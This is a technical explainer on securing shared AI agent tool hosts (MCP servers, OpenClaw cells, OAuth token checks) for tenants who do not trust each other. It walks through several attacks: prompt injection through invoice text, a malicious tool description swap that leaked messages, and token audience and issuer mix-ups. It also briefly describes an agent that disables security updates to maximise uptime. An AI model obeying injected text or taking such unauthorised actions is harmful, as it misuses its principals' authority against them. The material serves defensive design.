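# Running AI agent tools for users who do not trust each other: what a zero-trust tool host requires

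## What a tool host is, and the terms needed to judge one

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The model only produces text. To search a mailbox, run a script or pay out money, it writes a structured request, called a tool call, that names a tool and supplies its arguments. A tool host is the server software that receives tool calls, decides whether to allow them and executes them. Many agents and tool hosts communicate over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that the AI company Anthropic popularised from November 2024. By May 2026 MCP had become the de facto standard for connecting AI services, according to the US National Security Agency's information sheet *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). Developers built most tool hosts for one person or one trusting team, and problems arise when people who do not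 trust each other share one.

Acme and Birch, two invented competitors, rent the same hosted agent service. Each company's agent reads customer email, runs a script on attached invoices, queries a database of orders and can issue refunds. A manager at each company approves large refunds by phone. A customer emails Acme asking for a 480-euro refund, which is large enough to need the manager's approval.

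Acme and Birch are tenants. A tenant is an organisation or person whose data and authority the host must keep separate from other tenants'. The host operator administers the machines and software on which the tenants' agents and tools run. Here, the operator is the firm that sells the service.

### The path of one tool call

An Acme employee asks the agent to deal with the morning's refund requests. The AI application puts that request into the model's context window, the text from which the model produces its next output, together with a list of available tools. Each entry in the list gives a tool's name, a description and a schema for its arguments. The model first calls the mail tool, and the customer's message comes back into the context window. It then runs the script on the invoice and looks up the order. At last it asks for the refund, and the message that reaches the tool host looks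 roughly like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": { "order": "A-1041", "amount_eur": 480 }
  }
}
```

The model chose the tool's name and the arguments. The client, which is ordinary software, built the rest of the request. It also adds metadata that MCP requires on every request (left out above) and the caller's credential if the server requires one. The server checks the call, runs the tool, and returns the result to the client, which adds it to the model's context window. The model then tells the employee that the refund has gone through, but that statement is also model output, so it is not evidence that any money moved.

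On the account in *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026), the user did not choose the number 480 directly, and nobody could derive it from the user's identity. The model sampled it from a distribution that depends on everything in the context window, including the customer's email. The tool host usually cannot see that email. In the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the AI application, and servers receive only the context they need. So the refund tool gets an order number and an amount, but not the reasons for either.

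The same document uses "host" for the AI application, which creates one client for each server it connects to. A tool host is at the other end of the connection, and consists of what MCP calls a server plus the machinery that runs the tools.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes MCP tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke them without a person choosing each one. It recommends but does not require that a human always be able to deny a call. It does require servers to validate all inputs, implement access controls, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs.

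The revision of 28 July 2026 increased the share of a request that the model writes. In earlier versions, a server could link calls through a session, whose identifier travelled in a transport header that the model did not see. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records the removal of these sessions. A server that needs to keep state between calls now returns a handle, a string such as `basket_id`, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument. In a post on the release candidate, the maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026) count this as a gain because a model can combine handles across tools and pass them between steps. On a shared host, it also means that Birch's agent can emit a string that happens to name Acme's workspace. The specification's guidance on tool design therefore treats a handle as a name and calls for authenticated servers to check, on every call, that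 the caller is authorised to use it.

### Principals, boundaries and two principles from 1975

To check authorisation, the host needs to know whose authority a call carries. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder that is still the usual source for these terms, defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and so the unit of accountability. On a tool host, a principal can be a user, an agent or a service. Authenticating a principal means verifying its identity, and authorising it means granting it access to something. A capability is an unforgeable ticket that names an object and proves that whoever presents it may use that object. An MCP handle on an authenticated server is not a capability, because holding it does not prove permission to use the object.

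A trust boundary is a line across which the host accepts nothing without a check. The refund crosses one between the open network and the host, another between the model's output and the tool that acts on it, and a third around the process that runs the invoice script. The tool's result also crosses a boundary on its way back, because it may contain text that somebody else wrote. The NSA sheet advises organisations to put agents, plugins, models and end users in different trust zones and to treat every output as untrusted input to the next step.

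Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial also sets out eight design principles, two of which recur in almost every later document on the subject. Least privilege means that every program and every user works with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder advise scepticism about any proposal to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because authority can change in the meantime.

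The fault that warning describes is still common fifty years later. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with five cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, contains a scenario close to Acme's. An organisation deploys an agent to triage support tickets and gives a third-party scheduling component broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component. The agent keeps relying on the cached decisions, and the attacker moves from there to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

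Least privilege applies to each part of Acme's refund. The invoice script should run in a sandbox, an execution environment that restricts which files, system calls and network addresses a program can reach. A credential's scope is the set of tenants, resources and operations it permits, and the refund credential's scope should be narrow. The agent does not need to hold that credential if a credential broker, a service outside the sandbox, keeps it and attaches it to permitted requests. Approval binding limits the manager's consent to exactly the refund shown on the phone, for one target, once and for a limited time. An operator who wants as little sharing as possible can give each tenant a cell, a complete separate copy of the host with its own process, storage and credentials.

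### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection means placing text where a model will read it in order to change what the model does. An outsider can do this without an account on the host. For example, a customer of Acme could attach an invoice with an instruction in white type for the agent to send the refund to a different bank account. The agencies give the example of a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

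The attack works because the agent is allowed to do things that the email's author is not. In computer security, a program in this position is called a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory, and users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system allowed the write, which destroyed the billing information.

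Hardy argued that the compiler drew authority from two sources, its licence and the user who invoked it, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. He noted that refusing file names in other directories would break legitimate uses, and that a special check for the billing file would not protect other sensitive files. Tymshare added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy proposed capabilities instead. The user gives the compiler a ticket for the output file rather than its name, and a user with no right to the billing file has no ticket for it.

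Acme's agent is in the same position as the compiler. It has Acme's authority to pay refunds, and a stranger's email suggests where to use that authority. The agencies describe a more direct case, in which a company gives a patching agent write access across its file systems. An insider asks the agent to apply a patch and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow both.

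Baig and colleagues argue that a language model is a worse deputy than a compiler because it holds more authority than each request needs, its choices aren't guaranteed to be correct, and it receives instructions and data through the same channel. They say the two standard remedies, using capabilities and requiring the deputy to check whose authority it is using, both assume that the deputy can tell instructions from data, which a model cannot do reliably. Filters that look for injected text help, but a filter that misses one injection in a thousand lets about ten through in ten thousand attempts. They conclude that the security argument should not depend on the model behaving well, and that the designer should put dangerous authority out of its reach.

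Their objection is fair for an agent that holds many capabilities and has to choose among them. It is much weaker for an agent that holds a single capability for a single order, where their own recommendation is close to Hardy's. Neither remedy covers everything in the refund case. If an injected line makes Acme's agent pay Acme's money to the wrong person, no data has crossed between tenants, so even perfect separation between Acme and Birch would not have helped, which is why the manager's approval is needed.

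### What zero trust asks for, and what it leaves open

Zero trust is an approach to security in which the system decides each request from verified identity and policy, and grants no trust based on where the request sits on the network. The standard account is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its definition calls for accurate, least-privilege decisions on each request "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". A policy decision point decides whether to allow the request, and a policy enforcement point lets it through or blocks it. Beyond the enforcement point is an implicit trust zone, which Rose and colleagues compare to the area past an airport security checkpoint, where everyone has the same level of trust. They want this zone to be as small as possible. This is a reason to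 put a check directly in front of each tool on a tool host, since a single check at login would leave every tool inside the zone.

Seven tenets expand on the definition, and most apply directly to tool calls. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource, so the order database, the script runner and the refund service each need protecting. The host secures all communication, including traffic that starts inside the operator's own data centre. Access to one resource does not carry over to another, and each grant conveys only the privileges the task needs. Before allowing access, the host enforces a policy based on current conditions, such as the caller's identity, the software making the request and its recent behaviour. Under the remaining tenets, the organisation monitors the condition of its own machines and collects information about traffic and access requests to improve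 its policies.

One tenet is looser than the definition because it grants access per session and allows the host to have evaluated the requester only "sometime recently". That may be good enough for looking up an order, but before paying out 480 euros the host should follow complete mediation and check the call itself. MCP's move to self-contained requests makes it easier to check each call, though a server can still neglect to do so.

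Rose and colleagues acknowledge that no enterprise can eliminate the risk, and that an attacker with valid credentials may still reach whatever the account may reach. For example, a stolen login from a human resources employee still opens the employee database. The policy engine must also be trustworthy, because an administrator who can edit its rules can make unapproved changes, so they recommend logging and auditing every configuration change. They also foresaw that an attacker might trick a software agent into acting on the attacker's behalf, although they had in mind agents that administer security systems. In 2020 they called the authentication of such agents an open issue. The tenets do not directly apply to anonymous public services, which matters to Acme because anyone can write to its support address.

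The larger gap is that Rose and colleagues write for an enterprise that guards its own resources, while Acme and Birch own neither the host nor the policy engine. Even in their case of two organisations working together, one runs the database and admits the other's staff. A later NIST draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), open for comment until 2 April, proposed a project to demonstrate identity standards on AI agents. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the project would focus on enterprises that keep visibility and control over their own agents, so it too would start from a situation different from Acme and Birch's.

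### Who may be hostile

| Party | What it controls | What it could do to the 480-euro refund |
|---|---|---|
| Another tenant (Birch) | A valid account, its own agent and its own scripts on the same host | Name Acme's order or workspace in a call, or read Acme's files from a script |
| An outsider on the network | Any request it cares to send to the host's address | Forge a caller's identity, or replay an old approval |
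| The author of a document or tool | Text that the model reads, such as an invoice or a tool description | Redirect the payment or raise the amount |
| The model's own mistaken output | Tool names and arguments | Ask for 4,800 euros, or refund the wrong customer |
| The host operator | The machines, the policy engine and the logs | Read both companies' data, change a rule, or rewrite the record of who approved |

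Tool authors belong in the same category as document authors because tool descriptions also enter the context window. The NSA sheet describes how researchers connected a malicious MCP server to an agent that could also access a user's WhatsApp messages. The server presented a harmless tool description at installation and replaced it with a malicious one after its second use, and the agent leaked the messages. Under MCP, clients are supposed to treat a tool's annotations, which describe its behaviour, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

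An agent can produce mistaken output without an attacker. The agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates to avoid reboots. The cause makes little difference to the host, since a wrong amount looks the same whether an attacker planted it in an invoice or the model misread a decimal point.

Baig and colleagues include the first four rows in their threat model by giving the attacker full control of the agent's context, arbitrary network requests and a valid low-privilege account. They assume that the attacker cannot run code on the server, obtain the database credentials or alter the server's source. The host operator can do all three as part of routine administration. Acme's agent runs a script on files that strangers send in, so the first assumption holds only if the sandbox contains the script.

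## Why a host built for one operator cannot simply be shared

OpenClaw is open-source software that uses a language model to do ongoing tasks across a person's accounts, such as watching a mailbox and sending an alert when a certain kind of message arrives. People run it on their own computer or server. By April 2026 it had 363,000 stars on GitHub, according to a United Nations University team that worked on deploying it across an organisation.

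According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, its central process, the gateway, holds the connections to chat channels, the configuration, the credentials and the interface that controls everything else. By default, the agent also runs shell commands on the gateway's machine without asking anyone for approval. Sandboxing is available, but the operator has to switch it on.

These defaults suit a personal assistant with one owner. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* supports one trust boundary per gateway, meaning a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. It does not support sharing a gateway among adversarial users. If Acme reported that Birch had read its conversations on a shared gateway, the maintainers would normally close the report, because the project does not promise to enforce a boundary between users of the same gateway.

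### What Birch could do on a shared gateway

Suppose the operator runs separate agents for Acme and Birch on one gateway. Everyone who can message an agent shares the authority of its tools. An older OpenClaw security page describes a shared Slack workspace where any allowed sender can get the agent to run commands, open web pages or access files, and can try to make it send out any data its credentials can reach. If Birch's staff could message Acme's agent, they could ask it for a refund to an account they control, and the request would reach the payment service with a valid Acme credential. An allowlist limits who can start the agent, but by default the model still receives quoted replies and thread history from people not on the list. Private sessions hide each user's conversations from the others, but all users still share the same tools. A shared host has to authenticate each caller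 and issue credentials for one tenant and one task, so that a message from Birch never carries Acme's authority.

A session key in OpenClaw selects the conversation a message belongs to. Like an MCP handle, it does not show that the sender may see that conversation. A Birch employee with operator access could list the gateway's sessions and open Acme's chat history, including the customer's email and the order number. People often report this as an insecure direct object reference, a flaw in which a caller opens someone else's record by supplying its identifier. The maintainers close these reports because they expect operators on one gateway to be able to read its sessions. On a shared host, the server must check on every request that the session belongs to the caller's tenant.

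Operator access allows more than reading. Anyone who authenticates as an operator has a trusted role over the whole gateway. With administrator rights, Birch could loosen the policy on Acme's tools or run commands on devices that Acme had paired with the gateway.

The maintainers do offer finer controls. OpenClaw's *Identity and roles* describes eight operator scopes, including read, write and admin. The gateway uses a request's parameters to work out which scope it needs, and refuses any method that has no assigned scope. Named roles can also hide other people's sessions and cap what a person may do, although the role boundary stays off until the operator configures it. The maintainers present roles as a way to organise people who already trust each other, even though these controls look much like tenancy.

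A role limits what Birch's own connection may request, but under the default settings Birch's agent can run a shell on the gateway's machine and read files there with the gateway's own permissions. Version 2.0 added shared sessions in August 2026, but according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026), the developers describe the sharing controls as neither tenant isolation nor a security boundary. On a host for strangers, no tenant should hold any role over the host itself, and the host should record the operator's own changes.

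By default, any agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox can also list, read, search and message every session on the gateway. Birch could tell its agent to search for the word "refund" and collect the names, orders and amounts of Acme's customers. It could also have its agent write to Acme's agent, which would be prompt injection from inside the host. Sandboxing Birch's agent would limit what it can reach, but sandboxing Acme's agent would not hide Acme's transcripts from unsandboxed agents. The operator can restrict session visibility or turn off messaging between agents, but the maintainers intend those settings for agents with different levels of trust under one owner, and still call for separate gateways when users are adversarial. Acme therefore needs storage that Birch's agent cannot query.

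Approvals in OpenClaw guard against commands the operator did not intend. They are off by default for commands on the gateway's machine. When they are on, an approval covers the exact request and, where possible, one local script file, but not everything the script may load as it runs. A more basic problem between tenants is that the approver may work for the wrong company. A Birch employee who is an operator can give genuine approval to a command that reads Acme's files. The 480-euro refund needs consent from a named person at Acme for that amount and recipient. The invoice script needs a sandbox that still confines it when somebody approves the wrong command.

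### Three ways to serve several tenants

An operator who wants to serve both companies has to choose early how much they will share. In a shared service, one copy of the host handles both companies' requests, and the software keeps them separate. The operator can instead run a cell for each company, or put the companies on separate machines.

| | Shared service | One cell per tenant | Separate machines |
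|---|---|---|---|
| Running cost | Tenants share idle capacity | A full copy of the host for each tenant, idle or busy | A machine for each tenant, plus its administration |
| Upgrades | Once for everyone | Once per tenant, in stages if the operator wishes | Once per tenant, possibly by different staff |
| Reach of one failure | Potentially every tenant | Usually one tenant, or all of them if the machine fails | One tenant, unless the machines share something else |
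| Whom Acme must trust | The operator and every tenant check in the code | The operator and the container boundary | Whoever administers Acme's machine |

The usual argument for sharing is cost. In *OpenClaw Multi-Tenancy*, KinthAI puts the cost of a virtual machine for each OpenClaw user at 5 to 15 dollars a month, however little the user uses the agent, or 5,000 to 15,000 dollars a month for a thousand users. KinthAI is a vendor arguing for a different design, and it counts users, whereas Acme is one tenant however many people it employs. The cost would matter to a service for thousands of individuals, but hardly to a firm whose tenants are companies that each pay out refunds of several hundred euros. Model usage, which can be a large part of the bill, costs about the same in all three designs.

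Sharing also makes upgrades simple, because a security fix reaches every tenant at once, but a mistake spreads just as fast. Asana's *Elevated application and API/Mobile errors* describes a configuration change that accidentally blocked network access between parts of the company's project-management application. The application and its API were unavailable for 24 minutes. Asana had already redesigned its core architecture into independent sections, or cells, and was considering using them to introduce such changes gradually. A cell can hold many customers, so it limits the spread of an outage but does not separate customers within the same cell.

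### The Asana exposure of 2025

Asana's MCP server also had a bug that, according to the company, could have exposed information from one customer's Asana domain to other users of the server. Asana released the server on 1 May 2025 so that customers could reach their projects through AI applications, and took it offline on 4 June when it found the bug. UpGuard (2025), a security company, quotes the notice that Asana sent to customers on 16 June. The exposure was limited to the projects, teams, tasks and other objects that the MCP user had permission to see. Nudge Security lists comments and uploaded files among the data at risk, and reports Asana's estimate that the bug affected about 1,000 customers.

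The bug appears to have been in the server since its release, so data could have been exposed for up to 34 days. Asana described a potential exposure, denied any hack or malicious activity, and let customers request logs to check whether any data had crossed between companies. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* concluded that the platform had been leaking data for a month, which is a stronger claim than Asana's statement supports. UpGuard found no indication that users had viewed other companies' data.

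Asana's notice mentioned only a bug in its code and offered a formal post-mortem on request, so the incident cannot show which check failed. It does show that an established software company can run a shared MCP server with such a flaw for a month, and that the flaw can expose data without an attacker. In a cell that held only Acme's data and credentials, a similar bug could have returned only Acme's records. Separate processes for each tenant would not have been enough if they had all used one credential to a common database.

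Customers learned of the problem slowly. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), a copy of the company's status page, lists "maintenance" on 5 June and first mentions a bug on 16 June. Neither entry mentions data. Service resumed on 17 June. Asana asked customers to check what they had recently accessed through the server and delete anything that belonged to another organisation. On the shared host, the same request would leave Acme relying on Birch, a competitor, to delete Acme's customer list.

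### Cells in OpenClaw's Fleet

In OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting*, the maintainers recommend cells for tenants who do not trust each other. An experimental command-line tool named Fleet automates the work. Two commands would set up the example:

```bash
openclaw fleet create acme
openclaw fleet create birch
```

Each command starts a cell in its own container, with its own chat accounts and access token. OpenClaw's *Fleet* lists default limits of 2 GB of memory, two processors and 512 processes per cell, so a runaway script at Birch cannot take all the machine's memory. The container has none of the special privileges that Linux can grant to a process, and programs inside it cannot gain any. Each cell also has its own network, so containers cannot address each other directly. Outbound connections are unrestricted by default, so a hijacked agent in Acme's cell could still send Acme's data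 to any address on the internet.

Fleet upgrades one cell at a time. It fetches the new version and replaces the container, keeping the tenant's data and settings. If the new gateway does not become healthy within about a minute, Fleet restores the old container. The operator can therefore try a release on one tenant before the others, and a version that fails to start briefly interrupts that tenant's service. But with 200 tenants, the operator has to run 200 upgrades, and a security hole stays open until the last cell has the fix. Backups also cover one tenant at a time, and the operator has to stop the cell first. The archive contains the tenant's secrets, so the operator has to guard it like a password.

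Fleet leaves several things that a commercial service would want to later designs:

- chat accounts or an entry point shared between tenants
- lighter processes for each tenant in place of full copies
- cells on remote machines under one supervisor
- a portal where tenants administer themselves, with billing

The maintainers say these features need explicit rules for identity, routing, authorisation and how failures spread, and they warn operators against imitating them by sharing one gateway. Without an entry point, each cell listens only on the machine's internal address, so the operator must add a proxy or a tunnel before Acme's manager can reach Acme's cell from a phone. If one proxy serves both companies, they share a component again, and a routing mistake could send Birch's request to Acme's cell. The request would fail there because it lacks Acme's token, unless the proxy attaches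 tokens for its callers.

Cells do not protect tenants from the operator. The maintainers write that "The Fleet operator and the host are trusted by every tenant" and list resistance to a compromised host as a non-goal. An administrator can read a cell's files, enter its container, replace its software and look up its access token.

The weaknesses of a shared gateway also remain inside each cell. Acme's employees share one agent's authority, which Acme can accept if they trust one another, but strangers also write to that agent through the support address. According to OpenClaw's documentation, putting the whole application in a virtual machine isolates it from the host but does not separate the agent, the credentials and the shell from each other. Red Hat (2026) met this problem when it offered OpenClaw on its Developer Sandbox, where users bring their own keys for model providers. Kubernetes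 namespaces, which partition a cluster, separated users from each other, but nothing built in separated an agent from its own infrastructure within a namespace. Red Hat's engineers treated the agent as untrusted, put OpenClaw in a separate namespace and designed the system so that the AI process would never see the keys in plain text.

Others have chosen cells for similar reasons. In *ADR-002* (2026), a design record for an independent project built on OpenClaw, the developers chose a gateway for each tenant over one shared gateway with separate sessions. Their considerations included corporate customers' compliance requirements, the different loads tenants produce, and the need to evaluate each tenant's policy in isolation. Cells also look like the better starting point for the service Acme and Birch rent. The tenants are few and each can pay for its own copy, while a single missed check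 in a shared service could expose one competitor's orders to the other. A service with thousands of small, mostly idle tenants might reasonably share, provided its developers can test the tenant check on every path to the data.

The maintainers leave fleets that span several machines to a separate software layer above Fleet, and the OpenClaw Foundation is developing a product of roughly that kind. In *OpenClaw Enterprise*, Lin (2026) announced an open-source control plane on 29 September, with support for multi-tenancy and "hard security boundaries". The software had not reached version 1.0, and Lin recommended it for internal pilots, with a reference architecture to follow. An internal pilot separates departments that answer to the same management, which is easier than separating two competitors on a rented host.

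### When the operator is the problem

Acme might not want to trust the hosting firm at all, because the firm could be a subsidiary of a competitor or its administrators could work under another country's laws. For tenants who do not trust the same host operator, OpenClaw's maintainers recommend separate virtual machines or physical hosts with separate administration of the software that runs the containers.

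Separate administration removes the operator from the parties that Acme must trust. If the hosting firm gives each company its own server but the same three employees can log in to both, Acme is better protected against a Birch script that escapes its container, but not against those employees. To protect itself from them, Acme has to run its server itself or hire someone other than the hosting firm to run it. It then pays for its own upgrades, backups and monitoring, and loses most of the convenience for which it rented the service. If the server is a rented virtual machine, Acme still has to trust the cloud provider.

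## Identifying every caller over an untrusted network

Whether the operator runs one shared service or a cell for each company, Acme's staff connect from offices and phones over networks the operator does not control. Anyone else can send requests to the same address. Before the host evaluates a refund request, it has to identify the person or program that sent it and the company that caller belongs to.

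### How many servers strangers can reach

A program can listen for connections on the loopback address (127.0.0.1, or localhost), which only software on the same machine can reach, or on all of the machine's network interfaces (0.0.0.0). OpenClaw's developers intended its gateway to listen on localhost, but according to *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents, misconfigured Docker containers, cloud deployments and users' own choices often put it on the public internet.

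Estimates of the number of reachable OpenClaw instances in late March 2026 differ by a factor of eight. *ASTELD* repeats reports of about 500,000, with over 15,000 open to known attacks that run code remotely. longform.social gives a count of 63,070 on 31 March by the scanning company Censys, which recognises OpenClaw by how the application responds. The lower figure is safer to use because its method is known.

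Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, sent an MCP handshake to 28,715 candidate addresses from two security search engines. Of the 7,973 that answered as MCP servers, 40.55% offered their tools with no authentication, 29% relied on a fixed token or API key, and about 30% used OAuth, the login standard MCP builds on. Most of the open servers the team sampled looked like tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database that let anyone query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

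Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) reports 12,520 reachable services on 28 April, four days after the company began scanning for them, and over 21,000 by 6 May. Some of that growth probably came from finding servers that already existed. About 90 had tools with names like `run_command`, and nine appeared to process payments. Censys listed the tools but never ran them, and it suspected that one alarming server was a decoy. In July, *Exposed by Design* (2026) confirmed only 640 production servers from eleven kinds of source. MCP servers have no predictable port or common register, so none of these figures is a complete count.

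SANS Internet Storm Center describes scanners that send the MCP handshake to servers across the internet, list the tools of any server that replies, and look for the configuration files and credentials of AI assistants. The operator should therefore let only a proxy listen on the public address, and keep the administration interface, the order database and the tool processes on loopback or private addresses.

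### Web pages that attack local servers

Listening on localhost does not protect a server from the browser on the same machine. Suppose an Acme employee runs a local MCP server for files and visits a malicious web page. The page's domain name first points to the attacker's server, but the attacker then changes the DNS record to point to 127.0.0.1. Because the name has not changed, the browser treats the local server as part of the same site, so the page's script can send it tool calls and read the replies. This attack is called DNS rebinding.

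The browser includes the page's domain in the request's headers. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) therefore requires servers to validate the `Origin` header and refuse requests with an invalid origin. This check only protects against requests from browsers, because any other program can send any origin.

Several official MCP libraries left this protection out or switched it off by default. OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists the problem in the Python library (*PYSEC-2026-1617*, 2026), the Go library before version 1.4.0 (*CVE-2026-34742*, 2026) and the Ruby library before 0.23.0 (*CVE-2026-63118*, 2026). The Rust library began accepting only loopback host names by default on 9 April 2026, according to Mondoo's *GHSA-89vp-x53w-74fx*. A local server that requires a token is much harder to attack this way, because the malicious page does not have one.

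### The login flow, step by step

OAuth lets a person authorise a program to use a service with an access token instead of their password. In Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, an authorization server logs people in and issues tokens. The client inside the AI application obtains and presents the tokens, and the MCP server, acting as the resource server, checks them. Suppose Acme and Birch each run their own authorization server, and the tool host accepts tokens from both.

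MCP makes authorization optional, but a host for strangers has to require it. When an Acme employee connects for the first time, the flow runs as follows:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The host answers with the status code 401 and a link to its metadata document.
2. The client reads in that document which authorization servers the host accepts. If the host sent no link, the client looks for the document at fixed addresses.
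3. The client fetches the authorization server's own metadata and checks that the issuer name inside is identical to the one it used to build the address.
4. The client identifies itself to the authorization server, preferably with a web address at which the server can fetch a description of the client. The July revision deprecates dynamic registration, in which a client enrols itself by sending a request.
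5. The client invents a random secret, records which issuer it expects to hear from, and opens the browser at the authorization server. The request carries a hash of the secret, a technique called PKCE, and a `resource` parameter (RFC 8707) that names the tool host.
6. The employee logs in and consents. The authorization server sends the browser back with a one-time code and, under RFC 9207, its own name in a parameter called `iss`. The client compares that name with the issuer it recorded.
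7. The client exchanges the code and the secret for an access token, and names the tool host again.
8. The client repeats its original request with the token attached, and attaches the token to every later request.

Many authorization servers issue tokens as signed JSON documents. Acme's would contain something like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.acme.example",
  "sub": "employee-17",
  "aud": "https://tools.example/acme/mcp",
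  "scope": "orders:read refunds:request",
  "exp": 1796468400
}
```

The fields give the issuer, the employee, the audience (the server for which the token is valid), the permitted operations and the expiry time.

### What the host would accept without each check

| Check on the token | What gets through if the host omits it |
|---|---|
| Signature | A token that Birch wrote itself, with Acme's name in it |
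| Expiry | A token that somebody copied from last year's log |
| Audience | A token that Acme's client gave to some other server |
| Issuer, matched to a tenant | A token from Birch's authorization server that names Acme's manager |
| Scope | A refund request with a token meant for reading orders |

The audience check is the easiest to overlook, because the token it rejects can be genuine. Suppose Acme's staff also use a free currency-conversion service that accepts logins from Acme's authorization server, and Birch secretly runs that service. Birch then receives a valid token each time Acme's client calls it. If Birch presents that token to the tool host, the signature, issuer and expiry are all valid, and if the two services use the same scope names, only the audience check stops the refund. Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, calls this audience confusion and ranks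 it as the most common exploit in production, but gives no figures.

The audience check depends on Acme's authorization server. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* notes that the `resource` parameter binds a token to its audience only when the authorization server supports it. Clients send the parameter either way, but if Acme's server ignores it, the token will not name the tool host, and the host must refuse the token. The operator should test whether the server supports the parameter before admitting a new tenant. Otherwise the tenant's logins may fail, and the quickest fix will be to turn off the audience check.

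If Acme and Birch both connect to `https://tools.example/mcp`, their tokens carry the same audience, so audience alone does not separate tenants. Giving each tenant its own address, as in Acme's token above, helps, and MCP encourages clients to name the most specific address they can. The host also needs its own table that ties each issuer to one tenant. Without that table, Birch can use its own authorization server to issue a correctly signed token with the email address of Acme's manager, and a host that looks people up by email would accept it. A shared host therefore needs to identify each user by issuer and subject together.

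### The issuer check in the client

The host cannot compare the `iss` parameter, because the authorization server sends it to the client. The comparison prevents a mix-up attack. Suppose the currency service now uses an authorization server that Birch runs. When an Acme employee connects to the service, Birch's server redirects the browser to Acme's login page and passes along the hash of the client's secret. The employee logs in, and Acme's server returns a genuine code. The client started the login with Birch's server, so without the comparison it sends the code and the secret there. Birch can exchange them for a token with the employee's authority over the tool host. PKCE does not help, because the client sends Birch the secret.

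With the issuer check, the client sees that the response carries the name of Acme's server, not Birch's as expected, and stops before sending the code anywhere. The earlier metadata check is also needed, because without it Birch's server could publish Acme's issuer name as its own and the comparison would succeed.

Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* explains that MCP is prone to this attack because an MCP application may deal with a dozen authorization servers, some of which it discovers only as it runs, whereas in classic OAuth many applications log in through one. Under the July revision, a client may still proceed if an authorization server neither sends `iss` nor advertises support for it. The maintainers expect a later revision to require authorization servers to send `iss`. An operator can already require this from its tenants.

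Revising the specification does not fix existing software. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth-based MCP servers before the July revision and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. Of these servers, 96.6% had flaws in dynamic registration. The team tested only servers that allowed dynamic registration and excluded 316 behind strict enterprise access controls, so the sample probably leaves out better-defended servers.

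Updating a library may not be enough either. *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, Model Context Protocol's guide to its official TypeScript library, explains that an upgraded program keeps using the 2025 protocol until its developer opts in. Issuer validation and the other new authorization checks are separate choices. If Birch or Acme reports that it runs the latest version of the library, the operator doesn't know whether its client validates the issuer.

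### Authenticating each request separately

While MCP had sessions, a careless server could check a token when the session opened and then trust any request with the right session identifier, so a stolen identifier gave the same access as a stolen token. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) forbids a server from relying on earlier requests over the same connection to establish who the client is. This matters on a shared host because a proxy may send Acme's and Birch's requests to the server over a single connection.

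Model Context Protocol (2026) presents the removal of sessions mainly as a way to scale, since any copy of a server can now answer any request. To do so safely, each copy needs the issuers' public keys, the table of tenants, and a policy for tokens that a company cancels early. If Acme dismisses an employee at noon, a signed token that expires at one o'clock still passes every check in the table above. The host can detect a canceled token by checking its status with the authorization server before each refund, which adds one network request.

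Clients should also include a name and version with every request, in the `clientInfo` field, but nothing verifies them. Birch's script can send the name `acme-support-agent`, and if a log recorded only this name, Birch's calls would appear to come from Acme. MCP's maintainers intend the field for display, logging and debugging, and advise against using it for security decisions.

Clients that use the older protocol will keep connecting for some time. A server that supports only the July revision should ignore any session identifier they send. The TypeScript library's standard entry point serves both generations of the protocol by default, so the operator has to apply the same token check to both or refuse the older one.

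### Identity headers and the proxy

An operator often places a proxy in front of its servers to verify tokens in one place. The proxy then tells the servers behind it who is calling, typically in a header. Birch could send a request with that header already filled in:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Authorization: Bearer BIRCH_TOKEN
X-Tenant: acme
```

If Birch sends a valid token along with a header naming Acme, a proxy that checks the token and forwards everything else unchanged will deliver a request marked as Acme's. The proxy has to delete any incoming identity header before writing its own from the verified token. It should also delete variants, because some web frameworks read `X_Tenant` and `X-Tenant` as the same header. The servers behind the proxy must accept connections only from it. Otherwise a script that Birch runs inside the host's network could bypass the proxy and write the header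 itself.

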